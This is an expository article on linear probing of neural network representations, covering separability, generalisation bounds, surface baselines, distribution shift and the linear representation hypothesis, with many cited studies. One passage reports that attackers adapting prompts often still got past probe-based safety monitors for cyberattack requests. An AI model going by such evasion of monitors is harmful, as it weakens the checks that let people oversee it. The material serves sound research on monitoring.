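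An affine step in a network, which multiplies the vector h by a matrix M and adds a constant vector c, can't make inseparable classes separable. A probe on the result has the score w·(Mh + c) + b, which equals (Mᵀw)·h + (w·c + b), where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. This is also a linear score on h, so any classes it separates were already separable before the step. An affine step that can be undone also preserves separability, even when the result has more dimensions than the original.

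It also limits one of the controls in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, which compresses each vector to 64 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. In the slot example, this compression would almost certainly lose no information, because the vectors span only 24 dimensions.

Nonlinear steps can create separability. For example, the ReLU unit max(0, x + y − 1) has the same values at the corners of the square as the extra coordinate that made the XOR labels separable. ReLU units are common in neural networks. A layer with random weights computes many such coordinates, and some combination of them may separate the classes. Alain and Bengio's random layers for handwritten digits are a practical example.

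In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured linear separability in a vision transformer at initialisation and during training. They used the 100,000 training images in Tiny ImageNet and tested, for each of the 200 classes, whether a hyperplane separates its 500 images from all the others. Their method searches for a half-space that contains the whole class and as few other images as possible. Finding one with no other images proves that the class is separable, but a separator may still exist if the search doesn't find one.

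They measured each block's feed-forward network before and after its activation function, the nonlinear step. With random weights, the search certified no class as separable at the input to the feed-forward network, but after the activation it certified between 65 and 111 of the 200 classes, depending on the block. After both 20 and 200 epochs of training, it certified 177 classes after the activation in every block, but still none at the input to the first block's feed-forward network.

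Wei and colleagues got these results from all 50 tokens, not [CLS] alone. They joined the vectors of [CLS] and 49 image patches into one vector, which has 19,200 numbers before the feed-forward network and 76,800 after the activation. After the activation there are only 1.3 images per dimension, well below Cover's threshold of two. Before the network there are 5.2, but almost any 500 images should still be separable from the rest because the class is so small.

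In the untrained network, the search certified up to 47 classes as separable after the affine part of the feed-forward network and none before it. That step can't change which classes are separable, so the counts probably depend more on how easily the search finds a separator than on whether one exists. The [CLS] vector alone has 384 dimensions, or 260 images per dimension, so separability there would be much less likely to arise by chance.

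A flaw in the data may explain why 23 classes had no certificate after training. The best half-spaces for these classes contained between one and four images of other classes, 40 in total, and the counts were the same in every block. Twenty pairs of identical images with different labels would produce this pattern, since no layer could separate them and each pair would add one image to the count for each of its two classes. Such pairs would also fit the final network's training accuracy of 99.98 percent, which means about 20 mistakes.

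### Separating true from false by normalising

In some cases, training produces weights that make the classes linearly separable only after a fixed nonlinear step. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a one-layer transformer trained on pairs such as "the capital of France" and "Paris". A pair counts as true if the second part is the one that usually follows the first in the training data. They proved that, with the weights that training tends to produce, the vectors for true and false pairs become linearly separable only after layer normalisation, which in their model divides each vector by its length.

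A simplified version shows why. Let the vector for a pair be

h = c + k(country asked about) − k(country whose capital is named)

where c is the same for all pairs, and c and the country vectors k all have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. For a true pair, the two country vectors cancel and h = c. For "France, Rome" we get c + k(France) − k(Italy), and for "Italy, Paris" we get c + k(Italy) − k(France). The midpoint of these two false vectors is c, the vector of every true pair, so no hyperplane can separate true from false.

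The false vectors have length √3 and the true ones have length 1. Dividing each vector by its length leaves the true vectors unchanged but reduces the false vectors' component along c from 1 to 0.58. A probe that thresholds this component at 0.8 now classifies every pair correctly.

The normalisation is the same for every input and contains no facts about capitals, but the cancellation depends on training. With random weights, the vector for "Paris" would have no special relation to the one for "France". Separability is therefore better evidence of learning in this model than in the slot example, where a probe can fit any grouping of the words. But in experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the model first memorised which attribute belongs to which subject, and only later began to separate true from false linearly.

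The separation also appeared when attention was fixed and spread evenly over the tokens and the training data contained only true pairs, so the model had never needed to tell true from false. When the model could learn where to attend, it attended only to the current token, so the information needed to recognise a false pair no longer reached the vector.

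## What does accuracy on new data add to separability on the training data?

Two hyperplanes can both separate the training sentences but classify a new sentence differently. Cover calls such a new point ambiguous. Accuracy on new data therefore depends on both the information in the vectors and which hyperplane the probe found.

### What a perfect training score guarantees

Even the worst of these hyperplanes will probably make few mistakes on new examples if the training set is large compared with the probe's VC dimension. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved this for classifiers that make no training mistakes. A classifier's VC dimension is the largest number of points for which it can produce every labelling. For a linear probe it is D = d + 1, or 769 for BERT-base, in line with Cover's count.

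The textbook chapter *Machine Learning* gives a short proof. Suppose some hyperplane makes no mistakes on the N training examples but would get at least a share ε of all new examples wrong. If we draw another N examples, it will probably make at least εN/2 mistakes on them. Now we pool the two samples, pair up the 2N examples at random, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which one goes into the training set. The training set contains no mistakes only if every coin puts the misclassified example into the other set. For a fixed hyperplane, this has a probability of at most 2^(−εN/2). A linear probe can label the 2N points in at most (2eN/D)^D ways, where e is about 2.718. Multiplying these two numbers, and doubling the result to allow for the "probably", gives an upper limit δ on the probability that such a hyperplane exists. Solving for ε gives

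ε = (2/N)·[D·log₂(2eN/D) + log₂(2/δ)]

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hyperplane that separates the training set has an error rate below ε on new examples. For the 15,552 training sentences of the BERT experiment and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ε = 0.67. This guarantee is useless, since tossing a coin has an error rate of 0.5. Using Cover's exact count instead of (2eN/D)^D only lowers ε to 0.668. With ten times as many examples, ε would be 0.1.

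So 20 examples per dimension make accidental separation practically impossible but are too few for this guarantee. Ruling out chance only requires separable labellings to be rare, while the guarantee has to cover every separating hyperplane, including the worst. Trained probes usually do much better than the worst hyperplane.

The guarantee also assumes that the training examples are independent and that new examples come from the same source. Sentences made by systematically combining a few word lists are not independent. Even if we drew them at random, the guarantee would only cover more sentences from the same lists. In the slot example from the previous section, the vectors fill only 24 dimensions, so with D = 25 and 15,625 random draws, ε is about 4 percent. But if we put a new adjective into the decisive slot, its term vector may be linearly independent of the 30 others. In that case,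 we could choose w to give the new word any score without changing any training score.

### What each kind of split tests

The value of a test set therefore depends on how it differs from the training set.

| Held out from training | What high accuracy rules out | What may still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | Memorising single sentences | Memorising words |
| Surrounding words | Reliance on particular contexts | Memorising the decisive words |
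| Decisive words | A look-up table of those words | Reliance on a fixed sentence pattern |
| Sentence patterns | Reliance on a position or phrase | Memorising the decisive words |
| Topics or sources | Reliance on one topic's vocabulary | Cues that all topics share |

A random split is the weakest test for template data. If we set aside a tenth of the 15,552 sentences at random, every word in them will almost certainly also occur in the training set. A stricter split keeps related examples in the same set. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed language models for what a user's request requires, such as looking something up or changing a booking. Part of their data is groups of eight requests about the same scenario, one for each combination of requirements. They never divided a group between the training, validation and test sets, and they reserved five of the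 25 topics for testing.

In the BERT experiment, accuracy was 95 percent with new surrounding words, 75 percent with a new sentence pattern, and 64 percent with new decisive words. The 64 percent doesn't show that [CLS] links a new adjective to the right sentence, because a classifier that knew the sentiment of every new adjective but ignored word order could reach 75 percent, the bag-of-words accuracy calculated in the previous section.

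The result for the new pattern is also weak because the pattern has no sentence about the city, so the previous section's classifier based on word and phrase counts would label all 144 test sentences correctly. The new opening may shift all [CLS] vectors in the same direction, raising or lowering every score. The probe would then misclassify many sentences of one class even if positive sentences still scored higher than negative ones. Refitting only the offset b on a few sentences with the new pattern would reveal such a shift.

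### Why a probe may fail on new adjectives

One explanation for the fall to 64 percent is that BERT's [CLS] vector has no general sentiment direction, only separate information about individual words. Another is that it does have such a direction, but training gave the probe a hyperplane that relies on the training vocabulary.

A simplified model shows how the second could happen. In it, each adjective adds two parts to the [CLS] vector. The general part is +0.1g for positive adjectives and −0.1g for negative ones, where g is a unit vector. The individual part is a random unit vector orthogonal to g, different for each word. A probe with w = g would classify every adjective correctly, including new ones.

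But the maximum-margin probe also uses the individual parts, because they widen the gap between the training classes. On a new adjective, they only add noise. If the probe is trained on k adjectives, half of them positive, it classifies a new one correctly with a probability of about

Φ(0.1²·√(k·d))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 768, this is 78 percent for 8 training adjectives and 94 percent for 32. The number of sentences per adjective doesn't matter. If the general part has length 0.07 instead of 0.1, 8 adjectives give 65 percent, close to the BERT result. An accuracy of 64 percent is therefore compatible with a sentiment direction that works for every adjective but that the probe mostly ignored.

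Training the probe on more adjectives, rather than more sentences, would help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy on new adjectives kept rising, that would point to a general direction. Checking whether individual words can still be decoded is less useful, because sensitivity to the wording may persist even in layers where the token has become harder to decode, according to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), which trained linear probes to recover each token from its vector.

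### Surface baselines

Good accuracy on new data can also come from the text rather than from anything the model computed. Researchers can check for this with a surface baseline, a text-only classifier like those in the previous section that uses the same labels and split as the probe. This is usually logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count words and short phrases and give less weight to those that occur in many texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both this kind of classifier and always guessing the most common class. It subtracts the strongest baseline's accuracy from the probe's best accuracy. Taking the best of many layers gives the probe an advantage unless the researcher picks the layer on separate data, as Choo and colleagues did.

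The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that distinguishes ten emotions reached 63.6 percent accuracy on held-out texts, 53 points more than the 10.6 percent it reached with shuffled training labels. TF-IDF reached 54.6 percent and a probe on the input embeddings 54.5 percent, so at most 9 of those 53 points need an explanation beyond the words themselves.

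How much a model's vectors improve on TF-IDF word weights depends on the concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) measured how often a classifier ranks a random text with the concept above one without it. For toxic language and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, a classifier using only TF-IDF scored between 0.90 and 0.98, because a few distinctive words identify these texts. For sentiment it scored 0.83, while a method using the model's vectors scored 0.97. The paper attributes the gap to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning a bag of words doesn't capture.

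*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classified passages of models' written reasoning by the type of step they contain. In all three models, probes on mean-pooled vectors beat the better of two text-only classifiers overall. The text-only classifier did slightly better on one type of step, breaking a problem into parts, because models use stereotyped phrases for it.

The probe and the baseline also have to be trained on the same amount of data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the TF-IDF baseline's score for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. Comparing a probe trained on 5,000 labels with a baseline trained on 500 would make the probe look better than it is.

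### When the baseline itself misleads

*Excess Separability*, the paper on detecting whether a model saw a benchmark during training, found a less obvious problem with subtracting a baseline. The paper trains a probe to distinguish the benchmark's questions from similar questions the model has not seen, and the baseline measures how well the two sets can be told apart using only their text.

In simulations with no real effect, a test at the 5 percent level should give a false positive about 5 percent of the time. The rate was 3 percent when the baseline had 96 features, but 99 percent when it had 1,200. The additional features made the baseline's weights harder to estimate from the same number of examples, so its accuracy fell from 65 to 57 percent. Subtracting this lower accuracy made a difference that came from the text look like the model's contribution.

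The paper compares the probe's accuracy across layers so that the baseline cancels out. It also corrects for surface differences with a placebo, in which the probe has to distinguish two groups of questions the model has not seen. But on real models, this correction varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the test result did under shuffled labels. Accounting for that variation raised the paper's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, above the 5 percent threshold.

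Surface differences are often easier to remove when building the data. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* uses pairs of sentences, one morally acceptable and one unacceptable, that differ in only one or two mild words, such as lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. A bag-of-words classifier still reached 63 percent accuracy on new pairs, because some of the contrasting words occur in several pairs.

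### How easily a probe learns the label

Probes trained on two sets of vectors can reach the same final accuracy even if one probe needs far fewer labelled examples, and a learning curve shows this difference. In *From Encoding to Generation*, accuracy on held-out texts was 58.7 percent with 80 training texts per emotion, 61.6 percent with 160, 63.2 percent with 240 and 63.6 percent with 320. The probe came within five points of its final accuracy with a quarter of the data. The last 80 texts per emotion added only 0.4 points, so more texts of the same kind would probably not help much.

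Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) summarizes the whole learning curve in one number, the description length. If two people have the same vectors but only one knows the labels, the description length is the number of bits that the one with the labels has to send so that the other can reconstruct them all.

In one version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block takes one bit per label if there are two equally common classes. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode and decode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the more probability the probe gives to the correct label, the fewer bits the sender needs to transmit it.

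Suppose there are 1,000 labels to encode, and a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 once it has seen 100 examples. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits, and encoding the other 900 takes 0.152 bits each, for a total description length of 237 bits. If a probe on another set of vectors needs 500 examples to reach the same probability, the total is 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the shorter description length shows that the label is easier to learn from the first set of vectors.

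On template data, the order of the sentences affects how many bits it takes to transmit the labels. If we shuffle the sentences, the probe has soon trained on every adjective, and even an arbitrary grouping of the adjectives takes few bits. If each block introduces new adjectives instead, we can tell from the number of bits their labels take whether the earlier adjectives help to predict them. An arbitrary grouping would then still take many bits.

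### When accuracy stops changing

Held-out accuracy can reach a ceiling just as training accuracy does. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* trained probes on mean-pooled vectors from 37 saved versions of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, from its first 36,000 training steps. One probe was trained to distinguish sentences with a morally loaded verb, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Averaged over all layers, its accuracy on held-out sentences was about 95 percent after 4,000 steps and hardly changed after that.

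How soon a probe succeeded depended on how much the words gave away. The table shows the accuracy of a bag-of-words classifier and the first saved version at which the probe averaged at least 70 percent:

| Distinction | Bag of words | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded or neutral verb | 86% | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative adjective | 80% | 2,000 |
| Moral judgement from context | 63% | 5,000 |
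| Grammatical or ungrammatical | 59% | 6,000 |

Early success is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a concept beyond its typical vocabulary.

To detect changes after accuracy levels off, the paper adds random noise to the test vectors and records how much is needed to push a probe's accuracy below 60 percent. For the probe on morally loaded verbs, the noise needed fell from 18.3 after 4,000 steps to 4.7 after 36,000, although accuracy stayed the same. Most of that decline came from the scale of the vectors. The same amount of noise distorts short vectors more than long ones, and vector lengths differ between layers and change during training. When the noise was scaled to the vectors, the amount needed rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0.

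Fine-tuning gave better evidence of a change that doesn't show up in accuracy. In the paper, three copies of an early version of the model were trained further, one on moral tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on unrelated text. The probe's best accuracy was 74 to 75 percent on all three. The copy trained on repeated statements tolerated the least noise, even after a correction for scale. That correction removed about two thirds of the gap between this copy and the one trained on tales, and the remaining difference was only just statistically significant.

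### Probes under distribution shift

The probe for moral judgements from context was also accurate on a much harder test. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* divided the sentence pairs into four types, according to whether the judgement depends on the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. It trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the contrasting words. On the fully trained model, the probe's average accuracy was 84.8 percent, nearly the same as its 85.8 percent on new pairs of familiar types. A bag-of-words classifier fell to 59.8 percent. At the start of the model's training, the probe scored only 55 percent on the held-out type, so most of its success depends on what the model learned.

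Probes can do much worse when the new inputs are longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did not generalise well to long prompts. One likely reason is that a linear probe on a mean-pooled vector averages the scores of the individual tokens, so a long harmless text can outweigh a short harmful passage. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score +4 each and all other tokens score −0.1. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is +0.93, but in one of 20,000 tokens it is −0.09, and the probe misses the harmful passage.

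Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with the highest single-token score or the highest average over ten consecutive tokens. These probes, which first pass each token's vector through a small neural network, did better on long prompts even though their training data contained none. The model was the same, so at least part of the failure came from how the earlier probes combined the tokens, not from missing information in the vectors. The probes also needed more varied training data to generalise broadly, and attackers who adapted their prompts to the probe still often succeeded. With a [CLS] vector, a researcher can't change the pooling, because it happens inside the frozen model.

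Choo and colleagues tested both new topics and misleading wording. They trained separate linear probes on last-token vectors from four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it changes anything in the outside world. They had only 1,600 training requests, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of a model such as Qwen3-8B, so only the test results are informative.

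On 920 test requests, which included new topics and new sources, the probes answered all three questions correctly 92.5 to 94.8 percent of the time. Three text-based baselines, one of which used the vectors of a separate text-embedding model, scored 83 to 86 percent. Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests whose wording suggests a wrong answer. One states how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock", then asks for that number. The title suggests a database search, but the answer is already in the request. On these requests, the probes scored 58 to 62 percent and the baselines 36 to 39 percent. The probes therefore relied less on surface cues than the baselines did, but misleading wording still often caused errors. On requests designed to mislead about whether processing was needed, the Llama 3.1 8B probe answered that question correctly only 67 percent of the time.

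## What does "linearly encoded" mean, and what does a failed probe show?

Choo and colleagues' probes often gave wrong answers on misleading requests, but the vectors may still have contained the right ones. A linear probe can fail even when the vector completely determines the label. The probe's accuracy depends on what information the vector contains and on how easily a linear classifier can extract it.

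### Information and accessibility

Information theory measures the uncertainty about a label Y by its entropy, H(Y), which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. The mutual information between the label and a vector R is the amount by which knowing R reduces this uncertainty:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

By the data-processing inequality, no computation on R can increase this number. A frozen model computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues argued that they don't contain less either if every sentence gets its own vector. Some function then maps each vector back to its sentence, and by the same inequality, that function can't add information the vector lacks.

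This condition probably holds for [CLS] from layer 1 onwards, because two different sentences are very unlikely to get exactly the same vector (ignoring rounding). The vector therefore almost always contains the information, even if in a complicated form, and a linear probe tests whether a linear function can extract it.

Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, but point out that this is hard to define. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. They restrict the reader to a set V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions on the vector:

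usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that a predictor in V can reach, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. For logistic regression, this is the lowest possible cross-entropy loss in bits. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss for predictors in V that ignore the vector. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

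Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original. A reader with limited computing power can predict almost nothing from it. Decrypting it increases the usable information but not the mutual information.

A vector with two entries can work the same way. The first entry, k, is a random bit that serves as the key. The second entry, e, is the label y if k is 0 and the opposite of y if k is 1. Neither entry alone carries any information about the label, but together they determine it. The four possible vectors are the corners of the square with the XOR labels, so no line separates the classes.

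| Vector | Mutual information | Usable by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| (k, e) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (k, e, k·e) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

On (k, e), the best logistic regression has weights of zero and gives both classes a probability of ½, which is no better than ignoring the vector. Adding the product k·e makes the classes separable, as in the earlier XOR example, so the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero. Usable information differs from accuracy. Some lines classify three of the four corners correctly, but logistic regression does not fit them because the added loss on the fourth corner would outweigh the reduction on the other three.

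The definition also assumes unlimited training data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure how much information a learner can extract from a given number of examples. With very few examples, a learner using BERT's high-dimensional vectors overfitted and extracted less information than a simple categorical model did. A probe trained on a small data set can therefore fail because of overfitting alone.

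### Three claims about linear encoding

People who call a concept "linearly encoded" may mean any of these:

- A hyperplane separates the examples with the concept from those without it.
- One direction tracks the concept in every context.
- The model's own later steps read the concept from that direction.

A perfect training score proves only that some hyperplane separates the training examples. Testing whether the probe's direction works in other contexts requires data from those contexts, and testing whether the model uses that direction requires intervening on the model.

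The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts as directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that it is several claims about different mathematical objects. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that such a claim is well defined only for a specific model, a location in that model, a definition of the feature and a data set. In the BERT experiment of Marion and colleagues, these would be bert-base-uncased, the [CLS] vector at a given layer, the sentiment of the second sentence and the 15,552 template sentences.

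### Many hyperplanes separate the same points

A hyperplane that separates two finite sets of points without touching any of them is never unique, because it will still separate them if we tilt it slightly in any direction.

Probes with very different weights can give the same training scores. In the earlier slot example, the vectors of 15,625 sentences differ in only 24 of 768 dimensions. Adding any vector from the other 744 dimensions to the probe's weights w changes every training score by the same constant, and adjusting b cancels the change. Suppose w has length 1 and lies within the 24 dimensions. We can make two new probes by taking two orthogonal vectors of length 5 from the other 744 dimensions and adding each to a separate copy of w. Once b is adjusted, both probes give every training sentence the same score as before. But the cosine similarity of their weights is only 1/26, or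 about 0.04, and they may disagree about a sentence with a new adjective.

A penalty on large weights removes this freedom by selecting the shortest w. This makes the result reproducible, but the choice of w is then due to the penalty rather than the model. Probe directions can also vary between training runs. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.71, or an angle of about 45 degrees, between probes trained with different random seeds for the same property of a puzzle-solving network.

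### Why a probe's weights may not match the model's feature

Even a unique w can differ from the direction in which the vectors change when the concept changes. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the vector is

h = cat·a₁ + happy·a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the directions in which the model stores the features. To read "cat" without interference from "happy", the probe needs a w that is orthogonal to a₂, not one that is parallel to a₁. If a₁ and a₂ are only 10 degrees apart, the w in their plane is 80 degrees away from a₁. The probe reads "cat" perfectly, but adding w to a vector would lower "happy" by almost as much as it raised "cat". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes the same distinction, between the direction that best predicts a feature and the direction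 in which a vector has to move for the model to treat the feature as reversed.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared the weights of 150 probes with the direction in which each probe's two classes differ. The probes used vectors recorded while two language models reasoned step by step, and predicted whether copying a vector into a run without written reasoning would lead to the correct answer. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the two directions are related, but the median angle between them is still more than 70 degrees.

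Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. For the two least similar versions, the weights had a median similarity of 0.82 on Llama and 0.84 on Qwen, while the differences between the class means had a similarity of 0.99. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on entirely separate questions would probably agree less.

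This makes the difference between the class means a more stable description of how the classes differ, but it isn't necessarily the model's feature either. If texts about cats are also happier than average, the difference in means will contain some of a₂.

Scaling affects the difference between the classes and the probe's weights differently. Suppose both are (1, 1), so their cosine similarity is 1. If we multiply the first entry of every vector by 10, the difference becomes (10, 1), but the weights have to become (0.1, 1) to keep the probe's scores the same. The cosine similarity falls to 0.20. Researchers rescale vectors like this whenever they standardise each dimension before training a probe. Yao and colleagues show that a probe can be identified with a direction in the vector space only after someone has chosen how to measure lengths and angles.

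### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether one direction tracks factual correctness across contexts. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression trained on the answer token's vector cleanly separated correct from incorrect answers on new questions.

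They then added a short exchange before the questions in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model gives a few reversed answers. The same probe now scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. If the vectors also encode whether it is opposite day, the combinations of day and correctness can form an XOR pattern. A hyperplane could then separate correct from incorrect answers within each context, but no single hyperplane would work for both.

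When Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, they found a direction that worked with and without the prompt. The first probe had evidently found one of many directions that separated the data, and not the most general one.

But the new direction also reversed in other conversations. After a conversation about whether the model is conscious, the probe reversed its ranking of the answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" The right answer to that question is open to dispute, but the same thing happened after a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras. Neither conversation had much effect on the results for general science questions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations may follow the role the model is playing. If so, the direction labelled "factual" partly tracked which answer suited the role.

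### Features that no single direction captures

A model can store a feature as a direction without making it linearly readable. Suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), and only one is active at a time. The third feature's vector lies halfway between the other two, so no line can separate it from both, though a nonlinear rule can easily identify it.

Garg and colleagues calculate how many more dimensions a representation needs if linear probes must be able to read its features. If at most k of a large number of features are active at once, linear probes require roughly k² dimensions, apart from logarithmic factors, while a nonlinear reader requires a number roughly proportional to k. Either way, the representation can store far more features than it has dimensions.

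Other features need more than one direction. Yao and colleagues mention an earlier finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A line can separate any one day from the others, so seven linear probes, one for each day, could all reach 100 percent accuracy. But no single direction represents the day, because the position along any direction rises and then falls as we go around the circle.

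Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found in *Patches of Nonlinearity* that vectors can be linearly separable but act nonlinearly in the model. They recorded the vectors of OLMo-2 models at the end of instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." A linear probe recognised the task from reworded instructions with more than 98 percent accuracy, although the tasks were not linearly separable in a two-dimensional projection. The researchers then copied the vectors from one or two layers into a run without the instruction. Copying two layers together improved the rank of the correct answer by more than the sum of the improvements from copying each layer alone.

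Part of this effect could come from the measure, one divided by the rank, which rises steeply near the top of the list. But the model's raw scores showed the same pattern. A transformer contains nonlinear steps, so it isn't surprising that the effects don't simply add up, but the probe's accuracy didn't show this.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" that transformer language models encode every feature as a universal linear direction. It also finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. Researchers have to test whether a given concept is one of those features.

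### What a weak [CLS] probe may mean

A low score on the [CLS] vector has several possible explanations, and each suggests a different check:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The information is absent | All probes fail, including nonlinear ones with plenty of data |
| The encoding is nonlinear | A small neural network succeeds on the same vectors |
| Other tokens hold the information | A probe on all tokens succeeds |
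| The training objective didn't gather it in [CLS] | The same architecture succeeds after different training |
| The probe's own training failed | More examples or another training method helps |

A failed probe can have more than one explanation. Absence of the information is the hardest to establish, because a probe no one has tried might still succeed. It is certain only where the architecture prevents the information from reaching [CLS], as it does at layer 0 or when [CLS] is the first token in a left-to-right model.

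In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear and nonlinear probes on word vectors from 16 language models, including BERT, to look for nonlinear encoding. One task was to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". The linear probe's accuracy was 80 to 100 percent in the early layers and then declined. In DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, it fell from about 90 to 30 percent. A probe with one hidden layer did better overall and declined less. For grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, both probes' accuracy stayed between 90 and 100 percent at every layer.

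Li and Subramani conclude that later layers encode word identity increasingly nonlinearly. The gap between the probes fits this but doesn't prove it, because there were only about five training examples per dictionary form, and the linear probe minimised squared error, so a different linear probe might have done better. Nonlinear probes can fail too. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached only 65 to 90 percent on grammatical form, well below the linear probe.

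### When similar inputs don't have similar vectors

Some researchers look for a concept by checking whether inputs that share it have similar vectors. A negative result is even weaker evidence that the concept is absent than a failed linear probe is.

The University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* compared images using late-layer [CLS] vectors from five vision transformers. The image with the most similar vector had the same artistic style less than 1 percent of the time. After a trained linear map from 768 to 256 dimensions, this rose to about 88 percent. The original vectors already encoded style, but raw similarity depends on all dimensions at once, and the objects in the images probably dominated it. The same vectors made it easy to find images of the same object.

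*Zero-shot style transfer and content/style probing*, from the University of Toronto, tested the linear map on photographs or styles held out from training, so the result doesn't come from memorising individual images. An algorithm made a million images by combining 1,000 photographs with 1,000 paintings. It applies a style by matching the averages and spreads of certain image features, so the linear map may have learned to detect these statistics, which are only part of what people mean by artistic style. The map also didn't completely remove information about the object. As the map's output dimension and the layer depth increased, a larger share of the wrong matches showed the same kind of object.

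Liu and Wu (2026) found a similar contrast in BERT's [CLS] vector in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*. They collected 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four sentence patterns, including the ditransitive ("She gave him a book") and the "way" construction ("He fought his way to the top"). They measured how well the patterns form clusters by comparing distances within and between patterns, where 0 means complete overlap and more negative values mean better separation. The best value for [CLS] was only about −0.072, at layer 4, but linear probes were more than 90 percent accurate from layer 2 onwards, and often above 95 percent.

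High-dimensional geometry can explain this. Suppose the first 767 entries of a vector are random with variance 1, and the last entry is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Two vectors from the same class are typically 39.17 apart, and two from different classes 39.22. The clusters overlap almost completely, but a probe that reads only the last entry classifies every vector correctly. Liu and Wu call layer 4 the point of "optimal linear separability", but their cluster measure can't show where linear separability is highest.

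Only the probes' held-out accuracy is informative, because five-fold cross-validation left 640 training sentences, fewer than the 768 dimensions. Even that accuracy doesn't establish that BERT represents the patterns abstractly. Liu and Wu found their sentences by searching for sequences of parts of speech, and every sentence in the "way" group contains the word "way", so a classifier given only the text might also do well.

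### Information in other tokens

Liu and Wu's probes were also more than 90 percent accurate on the vectors of the subject, verb, object and determiner. The information was spread across the sentence, so a researcher could have found it in those vectors even if the [CLS] vector had not contained it.

An attention probe combines all the tokens much as an attention head does when it updates [CLS], but it learns its query from the probe's labels while the model stays frozen. If an attention probe succeeds where a linear probe on [CLS] fails, the information is probably in the other tokens.

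The research group EleutherAI compared attention probes with simpler pooling on two left-to-right models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Probes on the average of all tokens usually beat probes on the last token in one collection of data sets, but the last token usually did better in another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging on the first collection, while those with one head had mixed results. No pooling method was best everywhere, which fits the small average differences Agarwal found between pooling rules.

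EleutherAI's comparison also shows how much a probe's training matters. An attention probe can imitate a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the last token, so with ideal training it should fit the training data at least as well. On the second collection, however, it wasn't clearly better on test data. Probes on averaged tokens did better with one optimisation method than with another, even with the same vectors and type of classifier.

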